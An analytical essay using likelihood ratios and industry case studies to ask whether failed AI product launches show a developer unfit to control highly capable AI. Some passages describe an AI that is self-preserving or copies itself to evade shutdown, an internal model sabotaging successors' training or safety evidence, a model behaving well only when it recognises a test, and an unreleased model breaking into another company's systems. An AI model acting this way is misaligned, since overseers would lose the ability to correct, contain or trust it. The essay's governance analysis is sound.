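odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is unfit, and believes that a major launch goes wrong at 60% of unfit companies and 40% of fit ones. The ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, so a failed launch raises the odds that the company is unfit from 1:1 to 1.5:1, which is a probability of 60%.

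Counting companies gives the same answer. Out of 100 unfit and 100 fit companies, 60 unfit and 40 fit ones have a failed launch, so 60 of the 100 companies with failed launches are unfit.

Now suppose that leaders overrule a safety warning at 30% of unfit companies and 10% of fit ones. Overruled warnings are less common than failed launches in both groups, but the ratio is 3, so learning of one raises the estimate from 50% to 75%. OpenAI's decision to release the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease is a real example, though a ratio of 3 may be too high for a warning that vague. If fit companies overruled such vague warnings 25% of the time, the ratio would be 1.2 and the estimate would rise only to about 55%.

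The starting point, or prior, matters as much as the ratio. With the same assumptions, people who start from different priors end up here:

| Estimate of unfitness beforehand | After a smooth launch | After a failed launch | After an overruled warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 14% | 25% |
| 30% | 22% | 39% | 56% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 73% | 86% | 92% |

Two people can agree entirely about what the GPT-5 launch showed and still disagree about whether OpenAI is fit to control highly capable AI, because they disagreed before the launch. If someone already thought there was an 80% chance that the company was unfit, and says the launch confirmed it, their conclusion rests mostly on that earlier estimate.

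To come close to proving a company unfit, say by raising our estimate from 50% to 95%, a failed launch would have to be 19 times as likely at an unfit company as at a fit one. If 60% of unfit companies have failed launches, then only about 3% of fit ones could, and it is hard to believe that fit companies botch launches so rarely.

The gap between 60% and 40% is also an assumption. It expresses in numbers premise 3 of Kaymakci's argument, that a company which fails with a consumer product will probably fail in the same ways with something dangerous. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, both groups would botch launches equally often, the ratio would be 1, and the launch would not be evidence either way.

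### Smooth launches have to count too

If a failed launch raises the estimate of unfitness, a smooth one has to lower it. In the example, 40 unfit and 60 fit companies launch without trouble, so someone who sees a smooth launch should lower their estimate from 50% to 40%. Before the launch, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the estimates they would lead to, 60% after a failure and 40% after a smooth launch, average to the original 50%.

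This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, called the general rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Where H is the claim and E the evidence:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the estimate before seeing the evidence, and the right side is the average of the possible estimates afterwards, each weighted by its probability. If someone expects the evidence to raise the estimate on average, they should have raised it already.

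The two possible changes need not be the same size. In the example of the overruled warning, only 20% of all the companies overrule one, and discovering that a company did so raises the estimate by 25 points. Establishing that a company is among the other 80% lowers the estimate by only about 6 points, to 44%. The two changes balance on average because the larger one is less likely.

Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with an example from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and attacked the trials in a 1631 book. The courts treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also treated a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches try to look virtuous. They did the same with fear in prison and the absence of fear. Someone who followed a single trial would hear only one of the two opposite arguments, and it could sound reasonable.

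A critic of OpenAI makes the same mistake by treating a chaotic launch as incompetence and a polished one as good public relations. Kaymakci does not do this, but he wrote his article after a bad launch, and it doesn't show what he would have concluded from a good one. Anyone who uses his argument must also count a smooth launch in the company's favor. With the illustrative numbers, one failed launch and one smooth launch cancel out exactly if they are independent.

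Developers have the same obligation. A company that cites years of smooth releases as a reason to trust it is treating releases as evidence of fitness, so it can't dismiss a bad one as irrelevant. Nor can it say that smooth releases show its care while rough ones show its willingness to learn in public. It may believe either one, but if a smooth release raises the probability that the company is fit, a rough one must lower it.

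### When several failures count as one

Kaymakci's case seems stronger because so much went wrong in the same week. Multiplying the ratios for three failures, at 1.5 each, gives 3.375, which raises an estimate of 50% to about 77%. But this is valid only if the failures are independent among fit companies and also among unfit ones, meaning that within each group, having one failure doesn't make another more likely.

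Suppose instead that all three failures have one cause, so that the second and third always follow the first, at fit and unfit companies alike. Once we know about the first failure, we learn nothing more about the company's fitness from the other two, so their ratios are 1 and the estimate stays at 60%. Most real cases fall in between. If the second and third failures each had a ratio of 1.2 once the first was known, the combined ratio would be 2.16 and the estimate would be 68%.

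Large computer systems often produce such clusters. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) argue that when components depend on one another, a problem in one can set off a chain reaction, and they reproduced this effect in a simulation. AI services also run on shared hardware. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which examined incidents at Microsoft, found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in services running large language models.

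At the GPT-5 launch, the broken router and the missing menu led to overlapping complaints, while the message limits and the incorrect charts had separate causes. So there was more than one independent failure that week, but fewer than the number of complaints suggests.

How much repeated failures should count depends on their shared cause. If three failures all happen because a company habitually ignores its own staff, that habit is part of the unfitness we are trying to detect, so they should count for nearly as much as independent failures. But if a chip shortage causes all three, the second and third are uninformative, because a shortage can hit a careful company as easily as a careless one.

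A failure that recurs after a company has promised to fix it can be stronger evidence of unfitness than an unrelated failure. xAI announced a review of changes to Grok's instructions in May 2025, but another bad change got through in July. Fit companies have first failures fairly often, but they should seldom repeat one two months after announcing a remedy, so the repeat could well be stronger evidence than the original failure.

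### How common are failed projects and launches?

How common failure is among all companies limits how much one failure can reveal. If 40% of fit companies botch a major launch, an unfit company is at most 2.5 times as likely to botch one, even if every unfit company does. A botched launch can then raise a 50% estimate that a company is unfit to at most about 71%. Someone who thinks the GPT-5 launch was damning therefore has to believe that fit companies rarely have launches like it.

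Statistics give some idea of how often software projects fail, though they vary with the definition of failure. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) repeats another source's claim that at more than two-thirds of companies, an IT project will probably fail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared estimated with actual costs for 4,677 of the 5,392 IT projects in their data, which were completed between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, and overruns were about as common as underruns.

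The average project, however, cost 1.8 times its estimate, because a minority went far over. In 495 cases, about 11% of the total, the cost was more than double the estimate. (The paper gives 26.5%, apparently as a share of the projects that ran over budget.) The most extreme was a small software job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. Ordinary failures in this field are therefore mild, but disasters are much more common than a bell curve would predict.

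The Australian Government's *Major Digital Projects Report 2026* covers 103 projects and describes most of the larger ones as on track and some as facing significant risks to their schedules and budgets. Reputation and resources offer limited protection against failure. IEEE Spectrum's *Trillions Spent and Big Software Projects Are Still Failing* (2025) describes software failures as "universally unbiased" because they happen in every country and to large and small companies. The US Federal Aviation Administration started work on a new air-traffic-control system in 1981 and gave up in 1994, after spending more than $2.6 billion, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why Software Fails*.

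The closest figures for releases that break in front of customers, as opposed to projects that overrun their budgets, come from DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, asked nearly 5,000 technology professionals what share of changes or releases made a service worse and needed a fix. The most common answer, from 26% of respondents, was between 8% and 16%. Another 38% gave a higher figure, and only 8.5% said 2% or less.

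In the same survey, about 56% of respondents said they generally restore service within a day of a bad release. OpenAI took roughly that long to respond to most complaints about GPT-5, so its response was creditable but fairly ordinary.

These figures are self-reported, and many of the releases they cover are small code changes that would get no press coverage. A flagship launch that forces a company to reverse several decisions in a week must be rarer. But serious incidents are routine in AI services too. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classifies 156 high-severity incidents, with causes ranging from faulty infrastructure to misconfigured models.

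A failed launch is also weaker evidence when it comes from a long record, because even a fit company will probably have had one. Suppose that each release goes wrong 8% of the time at a fit company and 12% of the time at an unfit one, which is again a ratio of 1.5. After 30 independent releases, about 92% of fit companies and 98% of unfit ones will have had at least one failure. Having had a failed launch then has a likelihood ratio of less than 1.1 and raises the estimate that a company is unfit from 50% to only about 52%. A critic who picks the worst release out of dozens and treats it as if it were the only one exaggerates the evidence. The number of failures per release is much more informative.

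Estimating a likelihood ratio requires comparing fit organisations with unfit ones, and none of these sources does that. They make it implausible that a failed launch alone is strong evidence, but we can't tell from them whether the ratio is 1.1 or 2.

### Why visible failures can mislead

Outsiders learn of only some failed launches. Suppose again that launches go wrong at 60% of unfit companies and 40% of fit ones, but that fit companies are more open, so the public learns of three-quarters of their failures and only half of those at unfit companies. The public then hears of a failure at 30% of the companies in each group. The likelihood ratio for a failure that becomes public is therefore 1, and hearing of one gives outsiders no reason to change their estimate, even though unfit companies fail more often.

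Openness distorts the record of overruled warnings more than the record of broken products, because warnings are easier to hide. OpenAI could not have hidden the removal of GPT-4o from the people who used it, but it could have hidden the testers' unease about the April update for much longer, and OpenAI was the first to reveal that unease. For warnings, the illustrative ratio of 3 would fall to 1 if fit companies disclosed them three times as often as unfit ones.

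Flyvbjerg and colleagues contacted 367 firms, but only 29 agreed to take part, and the sample left out cancelled projects. They suspected that firms willing to share their records perform better than those that refuse. If the same is true of AI developers, the companies whose mistakes are best documented may be better run than those that outsiders know very little about.

Popularity has a similar effect. A fault that affects one user in a thousand reaches only ten people if the product has 10,000 users, but at OpenAI's scale it reaches so many that some are bound to post about it. And a developer that keeps its best model for internal use has no launch failures, even though, as METR pointed out, internal use alone is enough to create some of the most serious risks.

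A fair comparison would use failures per release, adjust for the number of users, and give little weight to an absence of reported problems. Suppose that outsiders learn of only half of all overruled warnings, at fit and unfit companies alike. Hearing of none would then lower the estimated probability that a company is unfit from 50% to 47%. For an investigator with full access who found none, it would fall to 44%. An honest developer should want investigators to have access, because it makes a clean record more reassuring.

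### Acting without proof

The evidence from a single launch looks modest so far, but that doesn't rule out taking precautions against OpenAI being unfit, because the decision depends on the stakes as well as the probability. If a measure costs C whether or not the company is unfit, and prevents harm worth L on average if it is, the measure is worthwhile when the probability of unfitness is greater than C/L.

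Suppose that outside audits cost 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of harm at an unfit company. Audits are then worthwhile if the chance that the company is unfit is above 5%. Everyone in the table above puts the chance higher than that, including the person who started at 10% and then saw a smooth launch, so they should all support the audits. They don't need proof that the company is unfit, or even to think that it probably is.

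Barring the company from running such systems might do 55 units of harm, mostly through lost benefits, and prevent 100 units if the company is unfit. The ban is then justified only if the probability that the company is unfit exceeds 55%. Someone who starts at 50% would cross that threshold after a failed launch but not after a smooth one.

The launch therefore hardly matters for precautions that impose little burden, because the stakes justify them whether it went well or badly. It can change the decision only for drastic measures, and a single launch with a ratio of about 1.5 is a weak basis for those, since small changes in the assumptions would reverse the conclusion. Premise 5 of Kaymakci's argument, that nobody should leave a company in sole control if it will "probably" fail, sets the threshold higher than necessary. When failure could be catastrophic, a one-in-ten chance of it would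 be reason enough for some outside control. But lowering the threshold makes the argument apply to every developer with a similar chance of failing, including those whose launches have gone well.

Governments already act on this principle in less dangerous fields. The UK's National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) rates major public projects by how likely they are to meet their objectives on time and within budget. If it has recently reviewed or supported a project, it replaces the project leader's rating with an independent one. In March 2026, 34 of its 189 projects had a red rating (NISTA, 2026). A red rating "does not mean failure", but it brings closer scrutiny and expert help.

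The calculation is only as good as its estimates of cost and harm, which are even harder to defend than the likelihood ratios. A precaution can fail to prevent the harm or cause some of its own. If a ban on one developer gave its lead to a more careless competitor, L for that measure could be close to zero or even negative. People may also be tempted to make L so large that any probability justifies any restriction. Anyone who does that is no longer using the company's record as evidence, because no launch, however smooth, could change the answer.

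## Does failing at an easier task show that a company cannot do a harder one?

Kaymakci's question reflects a familiar kind of argument, that because launching a chatbot is easier than controlling AGI, a company that fails at the launch will surely fail at control. The earlier examples used a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which presupposes some link between the two failures, but the strength of that link depends on what the two tasks have in common.

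Failing at an easier task shows that someone can't do a harder one if both tasks use the same ability, the harder task needs more of it, and the person was trying. Someone who can't lift 50 kilograms can't lift 100, but a weightlifter who puts down a light bar halfway through a warm-up hasn't reached his limit. If the tasks use different abilities, failing at one doesn't show that the person can't do the other, however much harder it is. Many good surgeons would be bad at running a restaurant.

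Both conditions are doubtful for AI developers. The work of launching a product overlaps only partly with the work of controlling highly capable AI, and developers say they knowingly accept mistakes in ordinary releases that they would not accept elsewhere.

### What launches and control have in common

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether a developer loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can look inside to see what the model is doing, and whether it is willing, or obliged, to hold the model back when something looks wrong. The first two are mostly technical skills, but the third is a matter of governance, and it is the part of control that a product launch also involves.

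Often the same people make both kinds of decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, gives the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough and on the development or release plans that depend on it. The board usually learns of these decisions afterwards. If a chief executive habitually lets good usage figures outweigh staff concerns, that habit will still be there when the concerns are about something dangerous.

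A company faces deadlines and has to admit mistakes in much the same way whether it is launching a product or controlling highly capable AI. The way it treats warnings also carries over, but less directly. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. But staff will use such a channel only if they expect someone to listen, and that depends partly on what happened to colleagues who objected to ordinary products.

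Skill at incident response transfers less well to controlling highly capable AI. A company that notices a fault on Sunday and starts to withdraw a model on Monday has shown that it watches its products and can act fast, which would also help in an emergency. But users were complaining loudly about the fault, and the model did nothing to prevent its own withdrawal.

Other parts of control hardly come up at a launch. They include alignment research, which is work on giving models the goals their developers intend, and containment, which means keeping a system within the computers, permissions and tasks its developer has authorised. A developer also has to protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

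Anthropic's policy describes how demanding this could become. It considers a model "highly capable" if the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. For such a model, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue convincingly that:

- neither misuse nor theft of the model would make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if the attackers had the backing of a leading state;
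- no insider could use it to cause a catastrophe, including the chief executive;
- the model did not acquire dangerous goals in training, or is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself for some other reason.

The developer would also have to allow for the possibility that AI systems had tampered with the evidence. The public failures in August 2025 did not test whether a developer could do any of this.

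A launch also tests skills that containment barely needs. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) describes a model that landed "with a thud" despite strong benchmark scores and praise from early testers. OpenAI had misjudged what its customers were attached to. That is a serious weakness in a consumer business, but a team could guard model weights very well without knowing anything about what customers like.

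### An example with two abilities

A simple model shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose each company has one ability at launching products and another at controlling highly capable systems, and that the two are jointly normally distributed across companies, so that each follows a bell curve. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, so that 0 is average and about two-thirds of companies lie between −1 and 1. The correlation, ρ, measures how closely the abilities go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if one fixes the other exactly. (Negative values are possible but seem unlikely here.)

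If a company's launch performance is x, then:

expected control ability = ρ × x

spread around that expectation = √(1 − ρ²)

A launch 1.5 standard deviations below average is among the worst 7%. If ρ is 0.2, a company with such a launch has an expected control ability of 0.2 × −1.5, or −0.3, with a spread of 0.98. The average company is about 0.3 spreads above that, so the chance that this company is below average at control is about 62%. If ρ is 0.8, the expected ability falls to −1.2 and the spread shrinks to 0.6. The average is then two spreads above the expected ability, and the chance rises to about 98%.

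The same bad launch can therefore be weak or nearly conclusive evidence. A likelihood ratio of about 1.6 would raise a probability from 50% to 62%, while raising it to 98% would take a ratio of more than 40.

However, whether a below-average company is unfit depends on how high the standard is, so the last two columns of the table use a low standard and a high one. The top row, which assumes no correlation, gives the chances for a company about which we know nothing.

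| Correlation | Expected control ability | Chance of below-average control | Chance of unfitness if only the worst 7% are unfit | Chance of unfitness if only the best 16% are fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 7% | 84% |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 62% | 11% | 91% |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 81% | 19% | 98% |
| 0.8 | −1.2 | 98% | 31% | over 99% |

If most companies are fit to control highly capable AI, one that botches a product launch is still more likely fit than unfit, even if skill at the two tasks has a correlation of 0.8. The launch also adds little evidence if nearly every company is unfit, because this one was probably unfit anyway.

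Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that excellent operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. If he is right, a company could launch every product flawlessly and still be unfit, so the case against OpenAI would not depend on the GPT-5 launch.

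Nobody has measured the correlation between how well companies launch products and how well they control AI, and only a handful of companies could supply the data. But we can calculate what a given overlap would imply. Suppose governance is the only factor the two tasks share, and that it accounts for a quarter of the variation between companies in how launches go and half of the variation in control. The remaining variation comes from things like computing capacity, marketing and luck for launches, and from technical skill for control. The correlation is then √(0.25 × 0.5), or about 0.35, and the chance of below-average control given our bad launch is about 71%.

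If outsiders could observe governance directly, its correlation with performance on the harder task would be about 0.71. If they found governance to be 1.5 standard deviations below average, the chance that the company is also below average on the harder task would rise to 93%. The decision to overrule testers of the flattering GPT-4o update is better evidence than a broken router because it is closer to a direct observation of governance, which affects both tasks.

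### The separate process for severe risks

Developers have a good reason to think botching a product launch is only weakly correlated with failing to control highly capable AI. They say they handle the most dangerous risks separately and more strictly.

OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that its process for reviewing general model behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its process for the severe risks it tracks. Before the GPT-4o update, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to monitor progress than to block releases. It also maintained that hands-on testers' judgment had always counted in red teaming, where people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and in its high-level safety checks. OpenAI's admission that one process was weaker also works as a defence. On this account, the flattery got through the looser process, so the episode is weak evidence about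 the stricter one.

OpenAI's careful handling of biological risk at the GPT-5 launch supports this, as does the expense it accepted a year later. In August 2026 it tightened the rules for training its most capable models, and the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff whose training runs fell short could not continue until they met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). OpenAI will stop work over a safety requirement but not over a confusing menu, so it does seem to treat the two kinds of problem differently.

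But the strict process covers only dangers that someone has already identified. OpenAI said its extensive testing was for frontier risks "we're aware of", and that it relied partly on real-world use for subtle or emerging problems. A new danger that at first looks like an oddity of tone or personality, as sycophancy did, goes through the looser process. That process is therefore part of how a company guards against loss of control, and its failures matter more than the defence implies.

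A company's strict testing process has the same leaders as its product launches. The hurried week of tests before the original GPT-4o launch was part of such a process. That is only one case, but pressure to meet a launch date affected work that was supposed to be protected from it.

### Developers can rewrite the strict rules

A strict process is also reliable only while the company is willing to keep it strict. Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023 and described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if necessary. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

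Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only if no competitor is close to building one, or if every competitor at that level can show strong safety measures and Anthropic's own fall short of theirs. Neither promise would apply in a close race against a careless rival.

The new version also weakened a commitment on security. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that protecting model weights from state-level thieves is now a recommendation for the whole industry rather than a unilateral commitment by Anthropic. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place.

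Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to what it had learned in two and a half years. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. By the time a longer laboratory trial ended, stronger models were available. Governments had also moved slowly, and no single company could provide some of the safeguards that later models might need. The think tank RAND, for example, judges its highest security standard for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could leave the most careless ones to set the pace.

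These may be good reasons, but the revision shows that competition affects product launches and also the rules for catastrophic risk. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

Williams and Freund initially disliked the revision but later viewed it more favourably. The old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. The commitment also gave the company a motive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. They would rather a company be honest about its limits than maintain a commitment it won't follow, though they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely assesses its own work.

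Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some now consider every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. Many expected Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

That expectation looks too pessimistic so far. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. In October, almost three months early, it met one of its new non-binding goals, which was to build an internal method that finds ways round its safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. (The verdict comes from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, so here too the company graded itself.)

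In late November, shortly after its stock-market debut, Anthropic took a more expensive step. It paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, in what Amodei called "costly delays" (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He said no particular security or safety problem had prompted the training delay. This is real evidence of restraint, but Anthropic could also have chosen not to pause, and the old policy was valuable mainly because it seemed to remove that choice.

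In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, with tougher safeguards. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* connects the rewrite to two events: one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI described the rewrite as part of a wider tightening, but the timing suggests that it learned it needed tougher safeguards at least partly from a failure of the strict process itself.

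A change of rules is ambiguous evidence. It looks worst when a company loosens a rule just before the rule would start to constrain it. Anthropic says it acted before reaching the higher capability levels so that it could be open about the problem, but a sceptic can answer that this was also the easiest time to remove the rule.

### Errors a company can take back

Developers can also argue that they weren't aiming for a perfect launch. Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing successive models to the public to learn from what goes wrong while the stakes are lower. OpenAI defended this policy in its account of the GPT-4o update, saying that its tests would never catch everything. A company that follows it expects some releases to go wrong. A failed release shows how much risk the company was willing to take, but the company may be capable of a much safer one.

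This defence has limits. Axios noted that the stakes of every major model launch are high, since training can take months or years and cost billions of dollars. OpenAI did not want to look foolish in August 2025. It accepted some risk of a bad week, but it did not plan the bad week as an experiment.

In April 2023 SpaceX launched its Starship rocket at full scale for the first time, without a crew, and lost it a few minutes into the flight. The company had chosen to fly early and learn from the result instead of spending years more on analysis. The explosion did not show that SpaceX was incapable of a careful launch, because in the same period it was carrying astronauts to orbit safely on a different rocket, under much stricter rules. A failure that a company was willing to risk doesn't show whether it could succeed at the first attempt. To judge that, we would need to know how much more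 time and money success would take, and whether the company would spend them.

But SpaceX, though right that it could accept losing the rocket, misjudged the damage the launch would do to its surroundings. A steel plate designed to protect the launch pad was not ready, and the company bet that the concrete would survive one launch without it. The engines tore the pad apart, and dust came down on a town several miles away. The US aviation regulator grounded Starship during the investigation that followed, and the rocket did not fly again until November.

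Anyone who learns by making recoverable errors has to judge correctly which errors are recoverable. OpenAI's record on this is mixed. It restored an earlier GPT-4o within days, but that didn't help users who had already acted on the flattering version's advice.

The judgment is much harder with a highly capable system. A self-preserving system of the kind Kaymakci feared in Bloomberg Government might have copied itself elsewhere, or someone might have stolen the weights. Switching off the official version would then achieve little.

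The error might also go unnoticed. In its policy, Anthropic considers AI systems that a developer uses heavily in its own research. Such a system could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about their safety, and so permanently raise the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic comments that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed. A company can't learn from a mistake it doesn't know about, so iterative deployment wouldn't help.

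Even if developers get no second chance with the real system, they can still experiment beforehand. They can study weaker models, attack their own safeguards and run systems in sealed environments. They can also leave time to reverse a decision, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones. But these experiments help only if weaker or confined systems fail in the same ways as the real one, so developers who rely on them are also inferring from an easier task to a harder one. A model that recognises a test, as GPT-5 sometimes did, could behave well in the experiment and differently outside it.

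OpenAI's leaders have moved somewhat beyond learning by release. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman co-signed in November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits have to be in place before anyone finds out what happens without them. A company that took risks with GPT-5 because it could undo them would have to behave quite differently when it couldn't, and the launch could not show whether OpenAI would.

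## Do small failures predict large ones in other industries?

No AI developer has yet lost control of a highly capable system with catastrophic results, so nobody can check whether botched launches tend to precede such disasters. Older industries have had many small failures and some disasters, and researchers have searched their records for a link between the two. The results depend heavily on which small failures the researchers counted.

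### Minor injuries and deaths

The idea that small accidents predict big ones has been popular with safety managers since 1931. That year Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Later writers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many people concluded that the proportions are roughly fixed and that accidents at every level have the same causes. If so, a company could prevent deaths by preventing cuts and slips, and a low rate of minor injuries would show that it was safe.

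Fred Manuele, a safety engineer and well-known critic of Heinrich, objected that nobody can check the ratios because the original records are not available. Even an accurate ratio would not show that minor and major accidents have the same causes. A plant might have 300 minor accidents a year, of which 290 are slips and cuts and 10 are faults in pressurised equipment. If only the pressure faults can lead to an explosion, a campaign that reduces slips and cuts from 290 to 100 would lower minor accidents by 63% without changing the risk of an explosion.

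Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, tested whether injury rates are associated with deaths, using 15 years of monthly figures for injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction companies. TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the number of work injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid for every 200,000 hours worked (about what 100 full-time employees work in a year). Firms use it to choose contractors and assess managers, although a cut that needs four stitches counts as much as a death. The researchers found no discernible association between the injury rate and deaths, and concluded that the two "occur for different reasons".

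That conclusion goes a little further than the published evidence. The paper doesn't give the number of deaths or the size of the effect, so readers can't tell whether there was no link or too few deaths to detect one. Its total of 3.26 trillion working hours also looks wrong, since ten construction firms would have needed about 109 million full-time workers to work that many hours in 15 years. In the researchers' favour, several of them had used TRIR to measure safety in their own earlier work, so the result was awkward for them.

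Their other main finding was that 96% to 98% of the variation in the injury rate is random. A company's past rate became a reasonable guide to its future rate only after at least 100 months of data. The reason is simply that injuries are rare. Hallowell and colleagues show this with the Wilson interval, a formula for the range in which the true rate probably lies:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

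If a firm records one injury in 200,000 hours of work, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is 0.18 to 5.66 injuries per 200,000 hours.

The problem is worse for AI because there are far fewer launches than working hours. If one of a developer's ten major launches fails, the same formula puts the developer's underlying failure rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. For a rival with three failures in ten, the range is about 11% to 60%. The rival's record looks three times as bad, but the ranges overlap so much that the difference could easily be luck. With so few releases, even the number of failures per release can't rank developers.

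### BP's Texas City refinery

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel on safety at its five American refineries, which BP did, chaired by former secretary of state James Baker. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is the prevention of rare, catastrophic accidents such as fires, explosions and releases of dangerous material, and it depends on things like equipment inspections, working alarms and careful hazard analysis.

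BP had become much better at personal safety. Before the explosion, it judged process safety mainly by injury rates too, so the improving rates gave it false confidence. It also collected some data relevant to process safety, but apparently did not understand or accept what the data implied about the risk of a major accident. The panel noted that other companies used injury rates in the same way.

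The small failures that BP counted were getting rarer before the disaster, but there had been other small failures that were more telling. The decline is therefore weaker evidence against the track-record argument than it looks. Texas City had two fatal incidents in 2004. Auditors at BP's refineries kept reporting the same problems, especially overdue inspections and tests of equipment. BP had not fully applied the lessons of process accidents at its plant in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000. The panel found cases of people tolerating serious deviations from safe practice at all five refineries. Some of this information never reached the top of the company in a usable form, because BP combined the refineries' figures as it passed them up.

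The panel's charter barred it from investigating the causes of the explosion, and it made no findings about other companies, so its evidence can't show that such weaknesses were more common at BP than at firms whose refineries never exploded. All five BP refineries had them, and the disaster happened at one. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigated the causes and blamed organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of BP. That supports the panel's view of the company, but it doesn't show how many companies with the same deficiencies avoided a disaster.

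Most complaints in the week of the GPT-5 launch were about the AI equivalent of slips and falls. A year without them would be equally weak evidence that a developer had its most dangerous systems under control.

### Hospitals that are good at one thing

Jha and colleagues (2005) used data from 3,558 American hospitals to find out whether those that treated one condition well also treated others well. They looked at ten measures of care for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, such as whether patients received aspirin within 24 hours of arriving.

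*Care In U.S. Hospitals*, a summary by the Commonwealth Fund, which supported the research, reports that 73% of hospitals in the top tenth for heart attack care were in the top quarter for heart failure care, and fewer than 1% were in the bottom quarter. Only 33% were in the top quarter for pneumonia care, and 41% were in the bottom half. If heart attack care and pneumonia care were unrelated, the pneumonia figures would be 25% and 50%.

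We can express this as likelihood ratios. By definition, a hospital picked at random has a 25% chance of being in the top quarter, or odds of 1 to 3. Learning that it is in the top tenth for heart attacks multiplies the odds that it is in the top quarter for heart failure by about 8, but multiplies the odds for pneumonia by only about 1.5. The 1.5 happens to match the illustrative ratio for a failed launch, so that figure is at least realistic for two tasks that one organisation performs side by side. (These hospitals were unusually good. The summary doesn't say how well bad heart attack care predicted bad care elsewhere, which would be closer to Kaymakci's claim.)

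Heart attacks and heart failure need similar drugs and often the same specialists, which probably explains the much closer link. Jha attributed the differences to hospitals' systems for providing consistent care rather than to individual doctors.

Later studies disagree about how much a hospital's quality of care varies between groups of patients. *Variations and inter-relationship in outcome from emergency admissions in England* covers deaths and readmissions in 20 groups of patients between 2005 and 2010. A hospital's results for one group were strongly associated with its combined results for the others. This suggests that something about the whole hospital affects its results, such as staffing or management. However, sicker local populations could produce a similar pattern if the statistical adjustments didn't fully account for how sick patients were.

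*Variations in the Quality of Care at Large Public Hospitals in Beijing*, however, supports Jha. None of the 39 hospitals did better than expected on all six outcome measures, or worse than expected on all six. Most of the measures were only weakly related, and the strongest positive correlation was 0.45. In the two-ability example above, a very bad launch was real but far from conclusive evidence about control when the correlation was about that size.

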